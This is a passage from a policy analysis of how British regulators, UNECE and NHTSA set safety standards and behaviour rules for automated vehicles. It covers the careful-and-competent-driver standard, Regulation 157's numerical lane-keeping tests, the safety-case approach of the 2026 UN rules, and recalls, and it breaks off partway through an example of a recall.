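Mobileye, a developer of driving technology, disagreed. It had turned its idea of safe driving into equations, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which cover principles such as keeping a safe following distance and taking care where a pedestrian may be hidden from view. Because the principles are general, Mobileye argued, they apply to any scenario without anyone having to list the scenarios first. It asked the Law Commissions to reconsider a code on this basis, but they kept to the earlier conclusion in their 2022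 report. Mobileye's approach does avoid listing every situation, but a formula for following distance still depends on assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and somebody has to decide how cautious those assumptions should be.

The Law Commissions' argument against a complete code does not rule out precise rules where they are feasible. Transport Systems Catapult suggested a machine-readable Highway Code as one layer of a vehicle's decision-making. The rules for human drivers were also becoming more precise. In December 2021 the government proposed that drivers passing vulnerable road users should generally leave at least 1.5 metres when going slowly and 2 metres when going faster. The existing rule was only that drivers should leave them as much room as they would another vehicle.

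Instead of a code, the Law Commissions proposed a forum where developers and regulators could discuss how road rules apply to automated vehicles. The model was Singapore, which had published Technical Reference 68 in January 2019. According to the Law Commissions, its section on basic behaviour arranges road rules in a hierarchy, with safety as the first objective and traffic flow as the second. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to overtake an illegally parked car. It also calls for vehicles to be tested against definite measurements rather than subjective descriptions, which is a more rule-based approach than Britain's.

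The Law Commissions were mainly interested in Singapore's working group, a panel of developers and regulators chaired by an independent expert. A similar British forum would promote consistent interpretations and explain to the public how vehicles deal with conflicting rules. In consultation, 71 of 75 respondents agreed with the idea and nobody disagreed. The Law Commissions' 2022 report recommended the forum, but without a specific statutory duty to create it or any power for it to change the rules. Such a forum could tell developers how regulators are likely to read a vague rule, though a court might still read it differently.

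### Three possible safety standards

The Law Commissions' third consultation, published in December 2020, also asked how safe an automated vehicle should be overall, and offered three standards. Of the 89 respondents, 51 favoured one of them and 38 proposed variations or alternatives.

| Standard | In favour | Main argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | The public will expect more of a machine than average driving | It is hard to define and measure |
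| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 | It is easier to quantify | It needs a workable definition of fault |
| Safer than the average human driver | 24 | It allows vehicles to start saving lives sooner | The average includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers |

Everyone agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed over how much safer. The argument for a small margin was that a vehicle only 5 to 10% safer would already save lives, and the technology would improve with use. FiveAI added that companies could not prove before deployment that they met a very high standard, so requiring one would deprive the public of the benefits in the meantime.

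Others doubted that the public would accept a small improvement. Society treats the worst human driving as a crime. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If automated vehicles only had to be safer than human drivers on average, one of them could occasionally kill somebody in the way a drunk driver might, and the regulator would count the death as part of an acceptable total. The Law Commissions thought this would be a real change in how society responds to road deaths.

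Average safety can also improve while some road users face more risk. Transport for London reported that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or suffered serious injuries in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. If automated vehicles halved casualties among car occupants but increased casualties among the other groups by 5%, the total would fall by about 130, although about 157 more people outside cars would die or suffer serious injuries. The Law Commissions therefore expected any standard to protect existing groups of road users from greater risk.

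The Law Commissions left the choice to ministers because it depends on which risks the public will accept. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish barristers, called this "quintessentially a policy decision". Technical experts can help estimate how many people each standard would save, but their expertise can't settle how much danger people should tolerate from a machine they didn't choose. The Law Commissions recommended legally requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard that included a comparison with the harm human drivers cause in Great Britain.

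They also insisted that the standard be measurable. They expected it to be most useful once vehicles were on the road, because proving a difference in safety beforehand could take billions of miles of test driving. A regulator could then use the standard to reassure the public after a crash, or to act against vehicles that fell short.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In 2022 the government proposed holding self-driving vehicles to the standard of a competent and careful driver. In the consultation, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it. Parliament then wrote the standard into the Act as "careful and competent".

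Section 1 of the Act sets the self-driving test that a vehicle must pass before ministers can authorise it. The vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features allows it to travel autonomously, meaning without a person controlling or monitoring it. It must also be able to do so "safely and legally". "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions. A vehicle can therefore pass even if it will occasionally break a traffic rule.

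The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when judging whether a vehicle is safe enough. Section 2 requires the secretary to prepare this statement with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use will make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

A fleet could meet one of these aims without meeting the other. If it was slightly safer than the average driver, it might improve road safety but fail to match careful drivers. A fleet that matched careful drivers could still make the roads more dangerous if it drew enough passengers away from buses, which are much safer than other motor vehicles. Section 38 requires the secretary to monitor the vehicles' performance and publish a report each year, so the second aim should get some scrutiny after deployment.

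The Act therefore sets the minimum standard, and the statement describes what a careful and competent driver does. The statement guides the secretary's decision but does not bind it as a rule would. Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect.

### Ten draft principles

The Department for Transport asked for evidence between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses. It then published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its *Statement of safety principles consultation*. The draft contains ten principles and sets a standard "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, the lowest the Act permits.

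| | Principle | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions |
| 2 | Maintain control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, even when something unexpected happens |
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Timely action, suited to the context, to avoid or minimise harm |
| 4 | Adapt to road and weather conditions | Adjusting the driving to keep safe margins |
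| 5 | Behave predictably | Driving in ways that others understand, and signalling clearly |
| 6 | Improve road safety for all | Minimising risk without increasing it disproportionately for any group |
| 7 | Interact safely with all road users | Consideration for those most at risk, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people |
| 8 | Interact safely with emergency services | Detecting their instructions and responding safely |
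| 9 | Operate only within design limits | Recognising the limits and having a strategy for when the vehicle might exceed them |
| 10 | Take account of the territory | Using representative data for any comparison with human drivers |

Most of the principles would suit a human learner driver. The department derived them from five themes that kept coming up in the evidence: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. It added principles 9 and 10 because automated vehicles also need to stay within their authorised limits and suit the country they drive in.

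The draft only partly answers the questions from 2018. Principle 1 mentions speed limits but no tolerance for exceeding them, so a developer would find it hard to justify a deliberate policy of speeding. The draft does not require audits of training data for bias, in line with the respondents who wanted to judge results. In 2025, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and the department addressed this through principles 6 and 7. Unlike German law, the draft doesn't forbid a vehicle to weigh personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone. Its only standard for such cases is that the vehicle should minimise the potential for harm.

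The draft statement gives the developer no firm answer about the ambulance in the narrow street. Principle 1 refers the developer to the Highway Code, which tells drivers to avoid mounting the kerb. Principle 8 covers instructions from the emergency services, but a siren behind the car is not clearly an instruction. Principle 7 protects anyone on the pavement. The draft does not rank its principles, whereas Singapore ranked safety above traffic flow. The statement is mainly meant to help ministers assess a whole vehicle before authorising it, though, and they can weigh how the vehicle handles an ambulance along with everything else. The developer still has to choose a policy before finding out whether the officials agree with it.

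### What the government left out

The department considered three further principles and decided that the statement needed none of them. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit. It preferred to use other parts of the regulatory system to deal with cyber resilience and explainability (whether people can find out why a vehicle acted as it did).

Of the 61 respondents who answered, 61% supported this approach and 26% disagreed, according to the department's summary of the 2025 responses. Some critics argued that approval happens at a fixed point before sale, whereas defences against hackers need continual attention. Others said that the public would not trust vehicles whose behaviour nobody could explain. The government has separately published its emerging approach to cyber security, but it has been less specific about explainability, which matters more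 for judging a vehicle's choices. Without an explanation, an investigator may find it hard to tell a sensible decision that ended badly from a poor one.

The department also left out seat belts, passenger wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigations and learning from incidents, because it considered these the duties of companies, while the self-driving test is about the vehicle. It left out how a vehicle hands control back to a person for the same reason. Conditions on the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the vehicle drives, can cover updates and shared learning. The licensed operator of a vehicle with no user-in-charge will deal with problems during a journey. This division keeps the statement short, but a vehicle could satisfy all ten principles and still be unsafe because of how its owner or operator runs it.

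### Measuring careful and competent driving

The department rejected a numerical safety target for the draft. Some people had suggested one, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance similar to that of the safest human drivers. But British trials and pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk also varies between types of road, local collision records are not always reliable, and crash figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

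These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a crash rate, but weaker ones for having no numerical benchmark once vehicles are in use, which is when the Law Commissions had expected the standard to matter most. Larger fleets can produce useful evidence. The department cited Waymo's research in the United States, which showed 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, but cautioned that these results came from one company and another country. Principle 10 would require any comparison to use similar locations and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, so the American figures could not show whether a vehicle is safe enough for Britain.

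The department decided to assess behaviour instead. The British agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and will first apply it to commercial pilots. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. UNECE also uses a numerical model of a driver in some of its tests, but the British draft does not.

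The approach depends on the department's assumption that if automated vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. The same inference is fairly plausible for people, because an examiner who watches someone drive for an hour can take ordinary human perception and common sense for granted. An automated vehicle may drive smoothly for an hour and then fail to recognise something that any person would. Some respondents in 2025 made the related point that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. The assessment will therefore need simulations and track tests of unusual cases as well as ordinary drives, and the department expects developers to draw on both.

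The standard also has no precise definition. A few respondents pointed out that court decisions on careless and dangerous driving provide no absolute test. The department rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined or measured one, but much the same is true of the standard it chose. When respondents described driving that was better than careful and competent, many of the behaviours they listed were the same as those for careful and competent driving.

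The department had other reasons for not setting a higher standard. The new UN regulation also refers to a competent and careful driver, and extra British requirements could delay vehicles that would save lives. Critics replied that the standard was unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. They also thought the public would forgive a machine less readily than they would forgive a person.

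The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports government-commissioned research on how the public sees the standard. In six deliberative workshops across three locations, participants learned about the subject and discussed trade-offs before forming a view. They showed moderate support for "careful and competent" as a benchmark. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than average driving, but they often found the phrase ambiguous. They tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than statistics. One participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

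This supports the government's decision to write principles about behaviour, since people can recognise what the principles describe. It gives weaker support to the level of safety the government chose, because six workshops can show how people reason about the standard but not how many people in the country would accept it. People who approve of the standard only after hearing it explained may also change their minds after a serious crash. Separate research by DG Cities, an innovation consultancy, found that requiring more than careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles.

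The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supported the draft as a strong and sensible foundation. About five years earlier, it had been one of the few respondents to prefer the standard of a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, because it thought careful and competent driving would have to be examined in detail, probably in court. The government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December 2026.

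## UNECE: numerical tests and the safety case

UNECE began by specifying automated driving in numbers. Its 2020 regulation on motorway lane keeping has formulas for how far the car must stay behind the one in front and when it must be able to brake in time. It also contains a numerical model of a competent driver. The rules UNECE adopted in 2026 for automated driving in general rely mainly on the safety case instead.

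### Two forums and the requirement for a driver

Two UNECE working parties deal with road law. The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1) oversees the traffic conventions, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes the vehicle requirements. WP.29 drafted the lane-keeping regulation, so the regulation covers the car but not what the driver may do while the system is on, which WP.1 was still discussing at the time.

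The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which WP.1 oversees, used to be a legal obstacle to driverless cars. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in 2016 still required a driver but allowed systems that influence how a vehicle drives, if they met UN technical requirements or the driver could override them or switch them off.

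Article 34bis, in force since 14 July 2022, removed that assumption. A vehicle now satisfies the requirement for a driver while it is using an ADS, as long as the system complies with the country's technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and the country's laws on operating such vehicles. This applies only within that country, so a car that can legally drive itself there may not meet the driver requirement in another.

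Article 34bis doesn't make the system a driver or specify who takes on the driver's legal duties. It also sets no safety standard, which makes the technical rules from WP.29 and national authorities more important. The United States never joined the Vienna Convention and belongs instead to an older convention from 1949, so the article doesn't apply there.

### Lane keeping by numbers

WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 157 in June 2020. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without further input from the driver, who must be available to take over after a transition demand. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h and includes rules for changing lanes. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians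 and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The central requirement is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation uses a simulated competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. If the simulated driver would have avoided a collision, the automated car must avoid it too. Otherwise the collision counts as unpreventable, although the drafters expected automated cars to avoid some of those as well.

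An annex describes two versions of this driver and applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals an obstacle, and the car ahead brakes suddenly.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a car that cuts in | It must drift more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, and the driver then needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk | The driver keeps comparing the two cars' positions and speeds to see whether their paths will conflict |
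| Delay before braking | 0.75 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Braking | Hard, reaching 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 seconds | In proportion to the risk, gently up to 4 m/s² and then up to 6 m/s² |

The first driver model reacts to emergencies, while the second anticipates them and can start slowing down earlier, but never brakes as hard. A particular crash may therefore count as preventable under one model but not the other. The regulation includes both as guidance without ranking them, so people can still disagree about what a competent driver could have prevented, even with numerical definitions.

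The test for a car that cuts in is more definite. The automated car must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds until the cars would touch if neither changed speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the relative speed v_rel, which is how much faster the automated car is going than the one in front. The formula assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², and the final 0.35 seconds works as an allowance for the time before the car is braking fully.

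The factor of 2 comes from the braking distance. A car that brakes steadily at 6 m/s² closes the gap by v_rel² / (2 × 6) metres before it has slowed to the other car's speed. Dividing that distance by v_rel gives a time, which is the first term of the formula.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves into its lane at 24 km/h. The relative speed is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, so the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. At 10 m/s that is a gap of 11.8 metres, with 8.3 for braking and 3.5 for the delay. If the gap is 13 metres, the automated car must avoid the collision. If it is 11 metres, the car doesn't have to under this formula, but the system still may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy.

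The regulation also requires the gap to be measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The other car must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

The best argument for specifying behaviour in numbers is probably that the developer knows before the test what the car must do, and an inspector can check it on a track. Neither has to wait for a court to decide what a careful driver would have done. But choosing the numbers is still a policy decision. If the formula assumed braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6, the threshold in the example would rise to 1.35 seconds, or 13.5 metres, and a crash that began with a gap of 13 metres would become excusable.

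The lane-change rules also set how cautious the car must be. When the system detects no vehicle approaching from behind, it must assume that one is just beyond the range of its sensors, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may change lanes only if this assumed vehicle would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². WP.29 chose these assumptions for motorway lane changes, just as somebody had to choose the assumptions in Mobileye's formulas.

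### Why the numbers stayed on the motorway

The 2023 version more than doubled the maximum speed but still limited the system to the same kind of road. On such roads, the three situations in the annex cover much of what can suddenly go wrong ahead of the car. City streets add junctions, oncoming traffic, parked vans, cyclists and pedestrians, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

For example, the cut-in case has roughly four variables: the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, and how fast the other car moves sideways. With ten values for each, there are 10,000 combinations, which a computer can easily work through. A junction with a van, a cyclist and a pedestrian nearby needs 12 variables, four for each road user's position, speed and direction. Ten values for each would give a trillion combinations, even without varying the weather or the shape of the junction.

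Testers can handle a trillion combinations by sampling from them, but defining a pass is harder. When another car cuts in on a motorway, the aim is to avoid hitting it. At a busy crossing, a car could avoid collisions by never moving, so a useful test would have to specify how long it should wait for a pedestrian who might step out. That depends on what the pedestrian seems to intend.

This difficulty already arises in Regulation 157 when an ambulance approaches. An approaching emergency vehicle is one of the events that may lead the system to ask the driver to take over. If the system handles the situation itself, it may leave its lane to form a corridor only where national traffic rules or "common practise by other road users" require this. The drafters gave no figure for the "sufficient" distance it must keep from everyone, so even on a motorway the system has to meet a general standard.

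The regulators also relied on documents. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept to the approval authority, which carries out spot checks to see whether the argument is sound and whether the company follows the processes it describes. The overall risk must be no higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. The European Union relied on documentation even more in its 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles. According to a recital published on EUR-Lex, the systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement the performance requirements and tests.

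### The safety case moves to the centre

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two sets of rules for ADSs, covering driving from motorways to complex city streets. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two sets take the same approach but belong to different treaties. WP.29 also amended about 90 existing regulations to work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

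Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, analyses the January draft of the global technical regulation and explains what this approach involves.

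The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and the vehicle's life on the road. People inside and outside the company must audit it independently at regular intervals. This part of the rules is about the organisation, so an auditor might, for example, check whether an engineer who finds a fault can get a release delayed.

The safety case is about the product. A developer of driverless taxis might claim that its vehicles make way for ambulances without endangering pedestrians. It could argue that the vehicle detects a siren early enough, looks for a place to pull over, and asks for remote help if it can't find one. The developer would need evidence for each step, such as measurements of how often the microphones miss a siren in heavy rain. An assessor can reject the case if the evidence is weak or the argument leaves something out, such as an ambulance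 with its siren off.

Britain has used this method for much longer in other industries. Offshore oil operators have had to submit safety cases since the early 1990s, following Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The method was attractive because it made operators think through the dangers of their own platforms instead of working through a general checklist. The same reasoning applies to automated vehicles, which may use different sensors and software and so fail in different ways.

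The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can cover many more situations than a test driver will meet, but it is misleading if the simulated sensors perform better than the real ones. The draft therefore requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible and to understand the tools' limits. One way to show credibility is to run the same manoeuvre in simulation and on a track and compare the results. Authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

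Manufacturers must also keep checking their claims after the vehicles are on sale. They have to monitor how the system performs, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and revise their list of hazards based on what they learn. Each vehicle must store data about its automated driving in a standard format. If the taxis in the example keep stopping in front of ambulances, the developer has to report this and can't simply keep relying on the original argument.

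### What the 2026 rules require on the road

The behavioural requirements are short and general. The January draft provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". This looks stricter than Regulation 157, which covers only foreseeable and preventable collisions, but how strict it is depends on what counts as causing a collision. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light hasn't caused the crash in any ordinary sense. In harder cases, such as when a child runs out from between parked cars, somebody has to decide whether the automated car should have been going more slowly.

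The 2026 rules use a general comparison with a competent and careful driver instead of Regulation 157's formulas. The manufacturer must show in its safety case that the system is at least as safe as that driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* lists compliance with traffic rules among the performance requirements of the adopted text. This requirement leaves the content of the rules to national law, so a British developer deciding whether a vehicle should mount the kerb to let an ambulance pass still has to consult the Highway Code and the Highway Act 1835.

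The drafters found interaction with other road users harder to specify. One paragraph deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic, and a strict reading could cover almost anything a car does. Joining a motorway or waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, for example, may make other cars slow down. In April 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would treat such situations as normal interaction rather than violations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This helps with routine traffic, but in a crowded street compliance still depends mostly on how "unreasonable" is interpreted.

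Experts also disagreed over the definition of a road user. One from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with AI's effects on animals, proposed including animals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records the May discussion. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Others pointed out that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. They agreed to return to the proposal in July. The definition matters to developers because duties towards "other road users" would extend to whatever it includes.

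If a collision is unavoidable, the January draft requires the system to "aim to mitigate its severity", but gives no way to measure severity. A developer might count the people hurt or look at the worst injury, and the two measures can disagree about which collision is worse. Sidley's account mentions no ranking of people above property and no ban on weighing personal characteristics. German law contains both. A car built for Germany would still have to obey the German clauses, but a country that relied on this sentence of the draft alone would leave the developer to decide what makes one collision worse than another.

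### How the two agreements bind states

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under the 1958 Agreement. After WP.29 votes for a draft regulation, the UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and the draft becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. With 62 parties, that would take 13 objections. A party can opt out by objecting or by giving notice that it won't apply the regulation from the start. Regulation 157 has 57 parties.

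This procedure also determines when the regulation takes effect. The United Nations (2026) sent the formal notice on 30 July, so the six months run until about 30 January 2027, and the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations treaty record shows the same timetable for Regulation 157, with notice on 22 July 2020 and entry into force on 22 January 2021. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new regulation would enter into force in about a month, and Connected Automated Driving repeated this. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European association of car suppliers, gave a more realistic estimate of late 2026 or early 2027.

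The global technical regulation comes under the 1998 Agreement and has much less legal force. The vote established it, but it has no effect in a country until that country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text and, if it concludes that it can't, to explain why in writing. Countries may also set stricter rules. China told the drafting body in January that its national regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

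The agreements also differ in who checks the safety case. Under the UN regulation, a type approval authority checks it before the vehicle goes on sale. Under the global technical regulation, a designated assessor can check it, depending on the country, so the regulation can also be used in countries that don't require approval before sale.

The United States had no vote on Regulation 185, because it isn't a party to the 1958 Agreement. UN News named the country among the supporters of the new rules but did not report how individual countries voted. The 1998 Agreement requires consensus among the parties that vote, so a single vote against the global technical regulation would have blocked it. The United States therefore either voted for the regulation or did not vote. It more likely voted in favour, since its representative had said in January that the country was proud of the work.

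Despite American support for the rules, Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt them. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue convincingly that a system is safe is neither. The formulas in Regulation 157 would probably fit American law better than the newer approach.

### Who frames the test

A safety case gives the manufacturer much control over how its vehicle is assessed. The company describes the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, identifies the hazards, selects the evidence and may choose what to compare the vehicle with. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, and "no single approach is presumed better". One company could use crash statistics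 and another a simulated driver, and each would be tempted to pick the comparison that suited its product.

Honest companies are also at risk, because people who set out to show that something is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the crucial hazards, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Thousands of hours of paperwork had made them more confident but hadn't made the aircraft safer.

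The European Transport Safety Council raised a narrower version of this concern. It objected that, under the draft EU rules on driverless vehicles, an authority might check compliance with another country's traffic rules through an audit alone. It wanted tests on that country's roads, including a check that the vehicle notices when it has crossed the border. Regulation 157 has a similar weakness. Its approval form lists more than 50 countries, and the manufacturer declares in which of them the system has been assessed against local traffic rules.

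Supporters of the safety case can reply that a company that knows a fixed test can design for it, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A fixed list of tests also can't cover hazards that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote it, whereas a safety case requires the company, which knows the system best, to look for them. The authority can challenge the company's argument and demand more tests, and monitoring can later prove a claim wrong. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer.

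This reply is a convincing argument against relying on fixed tests alone, but it is weaker on whether authorities can find what a manufacturer has left out. That takes engineers who understand the system nearly as well as its designers do. Their expertise matters more under the 1958 Agreement, because a manufacturer can choose which country's authority to approach, and the other countries then accept the approval and must trust an examination they didn't carry out. When Switzerland asked about the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities, Britain's representative explained that they applied only to authorities that grant approvals.

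Monitoring has limits too, since it exposes a bad safety argument only after the vehicle has behaved badly on a public road. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". The FIA wanted regulators to watch real-world performance closely and change the rules as evidence accumulated.

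A sensible compromise would keep the safety case but have regulators set some of its tests. They could require all manufacturers to report results for the same scenarios, including some they hadn't seen beforehand, and could use numerical driver models where these work. Manufacturers would still have to look for other hazards, but they could no longer choose all the evidence. The drafting group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. By then, manufacturers' monitoring reports may show where common tests would be most useful.

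## NHTSA: guidance, crash reports and recalls in place of behaviour rules

In 2016 NHTSA asked companies to explain how their automated vehicles would handle ethical conflicts, but dropped the request a year later. The United States still has no federal rule on how an automated vehicle should drive. Instead, NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates the patterns it finds and presses companies to recall faulty software. This approach may not last, because NHTSA started planning tests of driving behaviour in 2026.

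### Safety, mobility and legality

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) listed ethics among 15 areas for companies to address. The agency started from three objectives that most people have when they drive: safety, mobility (getting where they want to go) and legality. Drivers can usually achieve all three, but NHTSA gave the example of a double-parked car blocking a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which most states forbid drivers to cross. An automated vehicle that waits behind the car is safe and legal but gets nowhere, while one that pulls out breaks the law and might meet an oncoming car. One person's safety can also conflict with another's, when a vehicle can protect one only by endangering the other.

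NHTSA did not say how a vehicle should resolve either conflict. It wanted companies to decide "consciously and intentionally", because software can contain an ethical rule that nobody intended, especially if it learned its behaviour from data. It also asked companies to develop their algorithms transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. It wanted the results to be "broadly acceptable", since they would affect people outside the vehicle too.

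NHTSA asked companies to describe all this in a safety assessment letter. For each of the 15 areas, a company official would sign a statement that the system met the guidance, that it did not, or that the area did not apply. The letter was voluntary, but NHTSA said it might require it later.

The policy's section on traffic law came closer to a practical answer. NHTSA expected automated vehicles to safely handle situations in which human drivers briefly break a rule, such as crossing double lines to pass a broken-down vehicle. It suggested companies record data to prove the manoeuvre had promoted safety. A developer could cite this to justify a vehicle mounting the kerb to make way for an ambulance, whereas German law requires the vehicle to stop and ask a person. But the guidance could not excuse a violation of state traffic law.

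### Why NHTSA dropped ethics

In September 2017 the new administration replaced the policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The agency cut the 15 areas to 12 by removing ethics, privacy, and registration and certification. In an endnote, it acknowledged that ethics and privacy were "also important elements for entities to deliberate" and referred readers to its website.

A voluntary self-assessment, which companies could publish themselves, replaced the letter. For each element, a company would state either that it had considered the element or that the element did not apply, so the form no longer had an option for admitting that a system fell short. NHTSA could not require companies to publish an assessment and did not approve the ones they published.

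NHTSA said it removed ethics and privacy from its guidance because its expectations in those areas had been unclear, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Secretary Chao Revamps Federal Policies for Automated Vehicles (Pt. 1)* (2017). An official told reporters that "more research needs to be done" and said the new guidance responded to public comments, of which NHTSA had received 1,126. No company had submitted a safety assessment letter in the year since the first policy.

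The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that had lobbied for changes and was pleased with the result, gave other reasons for dropping ethics and privacy. Its *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance* argued that ethics had to be removed because there was no consensus on the right ethical framework, and that privacy was a matter for the Federal Trade Commission. Neither reason appears in the guidance.

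In 2016 NHTSA told states not to turn its guidance into law, but it also urged them to require the safety assessment letter, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles soon proposed to do so. The 2017 guidance "strongly encourages States not to codify" any of it, on the grounds that conflicting laws could delay deployment. If the states followed this advice, no American authority would require a company to explain its ethical choices.

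### The case for correcting vehicles afterwards

In 2017 there was little agreement on which to base ethical rules for automated driving. Germany's ethics commission reported in June that year without agreeing on whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several. The Law Commissions later found no consensus in Britain even on whether automated vehicles should mount kerbs. An American rule would have imposed one contested answer on the whole country before driverless taxis were in regular service, and federal safety standards take years to change.

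Self-certification makes such a rule harder still, because a federal standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether its own vehicles comply. No engineer can test whether an algorithm is "broadly acceptable". NHTSA noted in a filing on the 2017 guidance that, even for ordinary safety, no single standard existed for measuring companies' methods. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation later agreed with NHTSA that it was too soon to decide whether automated driving needed new standards. Carmakers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Congressional Research Service also found in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) that manufacturers still had no consensus on design standards for the newer technologies.

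Correcting behaviour after the event also works much better on software than on people. When a court fines a driver for running a red light, other drivers carry on as before, but a company's software fix changes every vehicle in its fleet, often within days.

These are good arguments against a federal rule on ethics, but in 2016 NHTSA had only asked companies to be open about the rules they were already writing. That openness is more useful when people disagree about what a car should do, because the public can't guess what a company has chosen. Companies still made those choices after NHTSA dropped the request, but the choices were harder for the public to see.

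### How a recall changes a fleet's behaviour

Under the Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if they meet every federal standard. The risk can come from how a vehicle performs as well as how it is built, and the Act treats an automated driving system as vehicle equipment. Bad driving by software can therefore be a defect.

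Suppose that a company's driverless taxis keep stopping in front of ambulances. The process would usually go like this:

1. NHTSA notices the pattern from crash reports, complaints, videos or letters from city officials.
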